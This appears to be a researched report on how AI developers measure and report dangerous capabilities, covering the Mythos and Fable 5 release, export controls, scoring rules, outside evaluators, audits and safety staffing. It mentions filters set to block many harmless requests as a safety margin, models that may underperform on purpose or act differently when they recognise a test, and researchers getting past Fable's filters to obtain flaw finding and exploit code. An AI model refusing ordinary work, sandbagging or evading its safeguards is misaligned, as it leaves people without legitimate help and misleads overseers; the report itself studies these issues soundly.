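The important tests were now those of the filters. In one set of hacking tasks, Fable made no progress with the filters on, although nobody in that test tried to get around them. Outside hackers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepted that a universal jailbreak probably existed and aimed to make it slow and expensive to find.

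Axios pointed out that Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to a public release in less than three months. Better safeguards could plausibly explain the change, since the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. But Anthropic had not set a standard in April, so nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had become more willing to accept the remaining risk.

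The launch post also advertised Mythos 5 as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Two months earlier, Anthropic had cited similar capabilities as its main reason for not selling a model to the public.

### Epoch AI's review

By then many people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated. A common argument was that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos on several hacking tests, without any disaster. In May Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, matched Mythos in outside tests of finding flaws and writing exploits.

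Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after Fable 5 went on sale, examined the public evidence. It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model may improve at only one.

For exploits, the research group combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain, but even the low end of its interval is ahead of the trend.

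Epoch AI also explained why GPT-5.5 had looked equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that partners received in April. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, while newer and harder tests showed a clear gap.

The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, because every suitable benchmark was saturated. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may explain only part of this rise, because the organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

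Two other findings support that possibility. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier when someone already knows roughly where it is. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already used several AI tools on it, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those tools.

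Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Cisco's security chief had described a similar benefit in May, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). This saves a security team a lot of time, though it is less dramatic than discovering flaws that nobody else could find.

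To test the original claim properly, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same software, budget and instructions, then count the real flaws each found. Epoch AI found no public comparison of that kind.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

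Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way past Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

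A test result therefore played a part, but it concerned the filters. Nobody had discovered that the model was better at hacking than Anthropic had reported. The April results probably mattered indirectly, because a weakness in a filter is alarming only if the model behind it is dangerous, and Anthropic had spent two months explaining that such models were dangerous.

Anthropic responded by comparing capabilities across models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the Amazon technique gave an attacker nothing new. The government may still have had reason to worry, since a more skilful user might have got something worse through the same gap in the filters. Anthropic thought this unlikely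 because it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the technique had reached only that margin.

The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say which result had been decisive.

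Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

### Was the warning promotion?

TechCentral.ie reported accusations that Anthropic had overhyped its technology as rumours of a stock market listing grew. Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, replied that the company preferred to be open about the risks. The warning had commercial value. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence, called Glasswing good brand-building that would appeal to heads of security at large companies (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*).

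If the warning had been empty, independent tests should have found an ordinary model. They found a real jump in writing exploits and an uncertain one in finding flaws, so Anthropic was right about the ability it later said had worried it most. The dispute over the rest is reasonable. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50% in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

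A true warning can also be good advertising, so the accuracy of Anthropic's warning does not show why the company issued it. The best evidence would be what Anthropic's leaders wrote to each other before 7 April, which could show whether they had planned a general release, what changed their minds, and how much they discussed publicity. None of this is public. The timing is weak evidence, because the company had a funding round, a filing or a launch almost every week that spring.

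If the results were meant as promotion, another question is why Anthropic did not sell the model as well as publish them. One possible explanation is that it lacked the computing capacity to sell much of it. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up, told Nolan that he shared the company's concerns about misuse but thought it probably lacked the chips to serve such a large model widely. Anthropic had admitted that demand was straining its computers, and even in June it limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because of capacity.

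A shortage of chips would also have greatly reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos Preview. Suppose the model needed five times as much computing per token as Opus and sold for five times the price. Moving chips from Opus to Mythos would then have brought in no extra revenue, so Anthropic would have lost almost nothing by keeping Mythos off the market. If Mythos needed only twice as much computing at that price, the same chips would have earned two and a half times as much on Mythos as on Opus, and Anthropic would have lost a lot of revenue.

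To tell which is closer to the truth, an outsider would need the model's running costs, the company's spare capacity in April and May, its internal sales forecasts, and how many customers it lost to rivals. Only prices and general complaints about capacity are public. Annualised revenue rose from $30 billion in early April to over $47 billion in May without a general release, but nobody knows how much faster it would have grown with one.

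Some disadvantages for Anthropic are easier to see. The $100 million in credits was a real expense, though probably a smaller one than the list price. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, and said this hurt its relations with them. The export-control order then took its best models off the market for almost three weeks. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus warned investors about such actions.

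A chip shortage doesn't fully explain the restriction. A company that was only short of chips could have charged a high price or kept a waiting list, without limiting partners to cybersecurity. That limit makes sense if Anthropic was worried about attacks. But the company may have sincerely believed its warning and also welcomed and benefited from the publicity, at a time when it couldn't have served many more customers anyway.

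## Do the three uses pull the measurement in different directions?

A developer gains from a low score if a high one would oblige it to add expensive safeguards, but gains from a high score if it wants to impress buyers. Its research planners need an accurate score, because otherwise they would use computing power on weaknesses the model doesn't have or overlook real ones.

The strength of these incentives depends on the ability being tested. Few customers would buy a model for its knowledge of pathogens, so a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate that knowledge. In cybersecurity both incentives are strong, since security teams pay for hacking skill and the filters against misuse interfere with ordinary programming. The incentives conflict most in automated AI research, where crossing Anthropic's threshold brings demands for tighter security and closer outside review, while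 investors hope the company will reach it soon.

An incentive can affect a score only if evaluators have choices that change it. They have many, including some that look like technical details.

### How the reporting rule changes a score

Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20% of independent attempts, and its developer has set the threshold at 50%. Scored on a single attempt, the model falls well short. If the developer instead counts the task as solved when at least one of ten attempts succeeds, the model's score rises to about 89% (1 − 0.8^10, where 0.8^10 is the chance that all ten fail). Four attempts would be enough to cross the threshold (59%), but three would not (49%).

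The better rule depends on what an attacker could do. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run the model hundreds of times and check the results automatically, so even ten attempts may understate the danger. Someone who needs weeks of laboratory work to test each of the model's plans is closer to having one attempt. Customers usually want a model to get things right the first time. An honest developer might therefore give customers the 20% figure and its safety staff the 89% figure. Advertising the high figure while using the low one in the safety argument would be much harder to justify.

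Average scores can also be ambiguous. A model that scores 20% on a set of tasks may have a one-in-five chance on every task, or it may always solve a fifth of them and never solve the rest. If a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the score would rise to 89% in the first case and stay at 20% in the second. Small samples add noise, since a model with a true success rate of 20% will fail all of four attempts about 41% of the time.

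Whether the model is tested with safeguards can change the result as much as the number of attempts does. The table adds a filter to the example that blocks nine out of ten attempts at random.

| Test condition | Success on one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 20% | 89% |
| Filter on | 2% | 18% |

Only one of the four figures is above 50%. A developer needs the top row to decide how much protection the model requires, and the bottom row to judge whether that protection works. But real filters do not fail at random. An attacker who finds a reliable jailbreak gets every attempt through, so the top-row figures apply again. A low score with the filter on is therefore reassuring only if people have tried hard to get around the filter.

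Anthropic once planned to count a software task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Under that rule, a model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of passing a task. But when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in early 2025, it scored single attempts. This lowered the score in a safety assessment compared with the ten-try rule, though Anthropic may have wanted a figure that readers could compare with other published results.

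### Evidence that tests have missed abilities

The same assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet contains one of the clearest cases of under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic used part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 100% roughly matches a human expert. It reported 24% for the new model and 21% for its predecessor, but METR had already got 51% from the predecessor. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable because its infrastructure differed, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the 30-point gap between the two testers was ten times the 3-point gap between the two models, so the result is weak evidence of how close Claude was to an expert.

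The jump from 5% to 100% in the Naptime project, described earlier, was on a Meta benchmark. Meta had concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. In the next edition of the benchmark, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation, but tested the models the same way again.

Both cases are good evidence that the measurements were too low, but weak evidence that anyone wanted them to be. Good elicitation takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and a developer in a hurry will do less of it whatever score it hopes for. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want a high score on AI research tasks. If it had been skewing its results to suit each audience, it would have been strange to publish a score less than half of what an outsider got from an older model.

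Weak elicitation can be sensible when a model is far from a threshold. A low-effort test with a wide safety margin is enough then, as long as the developer switches to a thorough one before the margin runs out.

Developers sometimes leave out the conditions a reader would need to make these judgements. Google DeepMind did not state in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro how many attempts the model had on its hacking tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA with open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, accept that reason but object that outsiders cannot follow such changes without good documentation. A harder version also tends to produce lower scores, so a reader who compared o3's scores with published results for the original might think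 the model weaker than it was.

Outside testers have often had too little time to correct such errors. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers were still complaining in July 2026 of having days instead of weeks. Several groups also sometimes shared one connection to the model with a cap on use, which made large tests impossible.

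Short testing periods mostly lower results, because testers run out of time before they find the model's best performance. Charnock and colleagues point out that rushing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if nobody has time to repeat a surprising result.

Evidence that a developer had tried to distort a dangerous-capability result would look quite different. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. No comparable case from an AI developer's safety testing is public. McCaslin and colleagues also cite research on companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. Those cases involve ordinary performance claims, and they say only that similar problems might arise in safety work.

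The public record therefore shows that measurements are unreliable and usually too low, and that there is plenty of opportunity for bias. It does not show that release decisions or marketing caused the errors. Some evidence suggests they did not. OpenAI's repair of SWE-bench doubled its own model's score on a test it used for safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have applied stricter safeguards when they were unsure whether a model needed them. To prove bias, an investigator would need internal messages about which result people wanted, or a consistent pattern of stronger elicitation for sales than for safety on the same tests.

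### A result on the edge of a threshold

Choices of method matter most when a result is close to a threshold. The best public example is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. METR read a private version of the August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public version that the speed-up was still below the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

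The public statement fairly summarised the central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold. That omission favoured the interpretation under which the company had to do less. But Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the discrepancy, which it probably would not have done if it had been determined to hide it.

METR's own estimate of about 1.9 was no firmer. It measures how much faster scores have risen since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.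 The baseline is uncertain too, since a slow period before late 2025 would make the later increase look larger.

An analyst could therefore defend a figure above or below 2 without inventing anything. A company that tells regulators "not yet" and investors "soon" may be honest both times and still choose the emphasis that suits it.

### Does reuse keep a company honest?

Reusing results might also lead developers to measure more honestly. A company that advertises its model as the best in the world at hacking cannot easily claim in its safety argument that the model is bad at it. Exaggerating the ability to customers gives regulators a reason to demand stronger safeguards, while playing it down to avoid safeguards gives up a selling point. Research managers also push for accuracy because they bear the consequences of inaccurate results.

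This has worked at least in part. If Anthropic had played down the CyberGym result in its safety case for Claude Mythos Preview, it would also have weakened its pitch to Project Glasswing's partners. Likewise, Cotra could hold the company to its stock market filing, as well as its other statements, when she argued that it had already crossed its research threshold.

But the pressure depends on both audiences seeing results from the same test of the same model, with the same safeguards and the same rule for counting attempts. If any of these differ, a company can make a strong claim to one audience and a weak one to the other without contradicting itself. Anthropic could do this in biology, for example, because it tests protein design and RNA design separately.

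The speed of research can be measured in even more ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay for general readers, states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In informal polls that METR saw, staff guessed on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The risk report put the speedup in the pace of research at less than 2 times. All three figures could be correct, because individual output can grow faster than the pace of research. Anthropic can therefore publicise the eightfold figure without coming closer to its threshold.

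A vague threshold has the same effect as a separate test. If the threshold describes an outcome, such as replacing a world-leading specialist, a company can advertise an excellent score and still say that the score doesn't mean the model can do that. The company may well be right, as it seems to have been about the biology exercises with Mythos 5.2, but checking that its advertising and safety documents are consistent can't show whether it is.

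A company's research managers can work from accurate internal figures while the company publishes only a selection. Their need for accuracy therefore protects outsiders only if outsiders can see the same figures.

### Setting the rules beforehand

The simplest protection is for a developer to write down, before it sees any results, how many attempts count, which safeguards are off, how much computing power the evaluators may use, and what score would change the decision. In the worked example, this would prevent the developer from choosing whichever of 20% and 89% it preferred after seeing the results.

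The best tests change too often for a company to commit to the same ones for years, but when it replaces a saturated test, it can still commit to the number of attempts before running the new one. If it changes a rule, it could also promise to report scores under both the old and new rules for one or two models, so that readers can see how much of a change in the score comes from the rule.

Rules set beforehand do not help if the company rewrites them afterwards. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but still below it. That may lead to sensible decisions in most cases, but a company that makes an exception whenever a crossing seems harmless is relying on its own judgement when an advance commitment would have been most useful.

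### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which they think developers could easily extend to cybersecurity and AI research. A developer that follows it states, among other things:

- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods
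- the number of test questions and runs, with a measure of uncertainty
- what result would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability, and whether the developer registered this in advance
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them

A report of this kind would reveal most of the problems in the worked example. Readers would know whether the 20% figure was based on one attempt or ten, and whether a filter was on. The requirement to report disagreements might have led Anthropic to include the uncertainty from its private report in the public one.

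STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and satisfy the standard. The standard also cannot force a company to disclose every test it ran. Where publishing details would help someone misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. This works only if the body has the time and expertise to check the details.

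### Outside testers

An outsider who repeats a test can catch weak elicitation, as METR did with its RE-Bench score. How much this helps depends on the tester's access to the model, for which Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the lowest, testers send requests to the model, read its answers and get minimal background information. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they can examine the model fully, train it further and read comprehensive documentation. Charnock and colleagues suggest the highest level when a release decision depends on the results, but few outside testers have had it.

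Extra information can help evaluators even without deeper access to the model. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and the testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the answers made METR's staff more confident that the results were not misleading. The report also describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Models have become better at recognising tests, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises one can produce misleading scores even for its own developer, without anyone being biased.

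Testers depend on the companies because the companies grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence. Testers are supposed to correct bias, but they could add their own if they soften conclusions for fear of losing access. Axios gives no example of a tester doing so.

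### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Evaluators present during training can also see results before anyone has chosen which ones to publish, which makes them the best available check on selective reporting.

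In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this kind of access for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's November findings, including the difference between the public and private risk reports, show how much the access can add, but also its limits. METR worked from Anthropic's records, scores and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it could correct Anthropic's interpretation of the data more easily than an error in the original tests.

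Another weakness is that the developer pays the evaluator. Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture, though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but an evaluator that hopes to keep a contract has some reason to soften its criticism.

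OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that their restricted access fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

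These first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they will provide little evidence of whether OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities accurately. A company with excellent embedded evaluators could still choose its own rules for scoring a hacking test.

### Independent audits

An auditor would check the company as well as the model, including who makes decisions and whether the safeguards are running. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues think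 neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

They found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. The remedies they propose address the incentives more directly than better tests would. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms so that developers could not shop for a lenient firm, and wait a set period before moving between an auditor and a developer. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as one does for financial auditors in the United States.

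The second level of assurance might already have caught several of the problems described here. An auditor with access to the test records could have found an error in the staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The survey asked staff how they used Anthropic's models, and METR discovered that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, which made the risk look slightly lower. The mistake was small, and METR was more concerned about the survey's sample size and wording, but a routine check should find such errors before publication.

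### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives the argument about consistency some legal force, since a company that advertised an ability but denied it in its risk assessment would have to explain the difference. But the exception would probably protect a developer that reported a defensible figure just below a threshold.

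New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to a summary by The Paypers, a news site. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned in less than ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or the loss of a government contract would be a much stronger deterrent. Incident reports do little to correct a test score, because they arrive only after something has gone wrong.

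Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. If developers keep releasing models at their 2026 pace, several generations will have come out by then.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) calls for federal rules that go beyond disclosure by requiring qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release based on the results. Amodei's November essay lists testing, audits and embedded evaluators among its principles for legislation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that states should remain free to set stricter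 rules. If testing were mandatory, testers would no longer depend on a company's goodwill. But a company that wanted to release a model would have more to gain from a low score, so the tester would need to choose the test conditions.

The state laws largely leave those conditions to the developer. An Illinois auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework will be able to object to a change from ten attempts to one only if the framework specified ten.

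## How are safety staff counted, and where do evaluation teams fall?

One estimate is that OpenAI has 15 people working on technical safety, and another is that it has about 200 working on safety. The estimates are only six months apart, so growth probably explains little of the gap. More likely, the people counting defined safety work differently. Neither estimate shows whether the total includes OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluators.

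### Why people count

Outsiders count safety staff partly because they have no good way to observe a company's priorities. In *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025), Stanford security scholar Herb Lin says the real test is whether a company will put its business interests second when its policy team raises legitimate national security concerns. He adds that nobody can know the answer yet. A headcount is available before such a conflict arises, and it looks easy to compare across companies.

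In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. He gave no percentage, and his description could cover people who write blog posts as well as people who test models.

A reputation for safety also helps with hiring. Amodei wrote in November that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice. Developers therefore have a reason to define safety work broadly, while critics who want to show neglect have a reason to define it narrowly.

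### A third of what?

The best-known target for safety work is a share of spending. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They list better methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities among the research needed, so by their definition at least the research side of an evaluation team's work counts towards the third.

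People cannot check this target with a headcount, because a share of all employees and a share of a research budget have different denominators. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 170 of whom work on safety. Safety staff make up 3.4% of its employees but 17% of its researchers. If the company then hires 1,000 salespeople, the first figure falls to 2.8% and the second doesn't change, even though the same people are working on safety.

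Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product and now has more than 5,000 employees. Safety staff almost certainly make up a smaller share of its workforce than in the early days, even if their number has risen every year.

Developers also spend most of their money on things other than staff. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's data page *Leading AI companies*. That is about three times its personnel expenses for the whole first half of the year, which were $3.152 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Some of the computing served customers rather than research. Still, a safety team's share of the research budget could be larger or smaller than its share of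 headcount, depending on how much computing it gets.

### What the estimates cover

The most prominent recent estimate comes from Parmy Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson calls it a "rough estimate" and likens the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. The numbers usually cited with the column appear in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news-curation site.

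An independent analyst's estimate from September 2025 covered the whole field of AI safety, including universities, non-profits and government bodies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) looked instead at whom the companies were trying to hire.

| Estimate | Method | Result | Does it include evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, March 2026 | A columnist's tally, with no published method or definition of "safety" | About 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4% | Unknown |
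| Technical safety staff across the field, September 2025 | A list of organisations, with staff numbers estimated from their websites | About 620 full-time equivalents, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI | Yes at specialist testing organisations; unclear at developers |
| Open jobs at leading developers, March 2026 | Job advertisements sorted by type of work | Research is 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI | No separate category for safety or evaluation |

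The 3.4% is an average across very different companies. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200. If the tally includes both numbers, that leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Mentat also points out that alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (handling product abuse) are different jobs. People who evaluate dangerous capabilities would probably be classed as red-teamers, but without Olson's list of roles, a reader cannot tell whether she counted them.

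Mentat presents the tally alongside the low grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave the same four companies for existential safety. The grades reflect how well prepared a company is judged to be. A company with a large safety staff could still get a low grade, so the grades do not help to establish how many people work on safety or whether evaluators are among them.

The 2025 count of the AI safety field treats evaluation as safety work when a specialist organisation does it. It lists 31 full-time equivalents at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at the British AI Security Institute, which together make up 100 of the 620 counted, or 16%. It is less clear how the count treats evaluation staff at developers, because each developer has only one entry, under one heading. Anthropic's 40 people, for example, are listed under interpretability, the study of a model's internal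 workings, though the company also does other kinds of safety research.

A reader objected that the count missed people who work on safety part of the time, and the analyst agreed. In the typical case the analyst described, a researcher might split the week between developing alignment methods and testing models on benchmarks, which the analyst classed as ordinary AI work. That researcher would not be in the total. The same test can be both an ordinary benchmark and a dangerous-capability evaluation, as SWE-bench Verified showed. Two people running it could be counted differently because one works at a testing organisation and the other at a developer.

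The list behind the total also has two entries for Apart Research, a non-profit, one with 10 people and one with 40. The analyst acknowledged that a few organisations might be missing. One critic thought the count was significantly too low because a lot of safety work happens at organisations that do not call themselves AI safety organisations, and expected this to outweigh the overcount from staff at safety organisations who do other work. The total is a reasonable guide to the size of the specialist field, but a poor one to staffing inside any one developer.

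Job advertisements are useful evidence because the companies write them. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work had become the largest category of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Over a year, its share rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Hiring in this pattern lowers the share of all employees who work on safety, regardless of what happens to research. At xAI, they counted 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, about ten times the size of the safety team that Mentat attributes to the company.

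Job openings are an unreliable measure of staff numbers, though, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet. The research category also includes both people who make models more capable and people who make them safer.

Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements every day, so someone could search them for evaluation jobs and track their number over time. Some jobs would still be hard to classify by title. For example, Anthropic has advertised for people to build the environments in which models learn new capabilities through reinforcement learning. Building these environments takes much the same skills as building automatically scored tests, and the same engineer could do both.

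### Where evaluation teams sit

The best-documented evaluation team is Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action. It had 11 people in December 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal's Sam Schechner, and about 15 when Goldman described it in September 2025. Its assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Such a small team supplied the evidence for one of the company's most important safety decisions, which is a reason not to judge a team's influence by its size.

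In 2025 the team was part of Anthropic's policy division, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The company's technical leadership oversaw its other safety and security teams, including the one that trains Claude to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Clark told Goldman that the placement was "very intentional", because the team's evidence was meant to guide public debate as well as the company. Unlike similar groups at other developers, the team was explicitly instructed to publicise its findings.

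Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She thought Anthropic's team probably gave the company leverage in Washington. Clark said the team's main purpose was to produce insights about safety, though he also expected its work to lead to a far larger market for AI.

Anthropic reorganised the team in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that the red team and two other teams would form the Anthropic Institute, a unit led by Clark that studies the risks of AI. According to The Verge, Clark became head of public benefit, and Sarah Heck took over public policy. The evaluators therefore left the policy organisation but stayed under the same co-founder. Someone who counted safety staff from an organisation chart might have missed them in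 both years, by filing them under policy in 2025 and under a think tank in 2026.

A count based on job descriptions could also go wrong when a description is ambiguous. In a CV submitted to Congress in December 2025, the team's head, Logan Graham (2025), described himself as responsible for "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". "Enhancing" might mean elicitation, building tools for defenders, or improving the models in general. A strict analyst could exclude him from the safety count because of that one word, although few people have done more of the testing behind Anthropic's safety framework.

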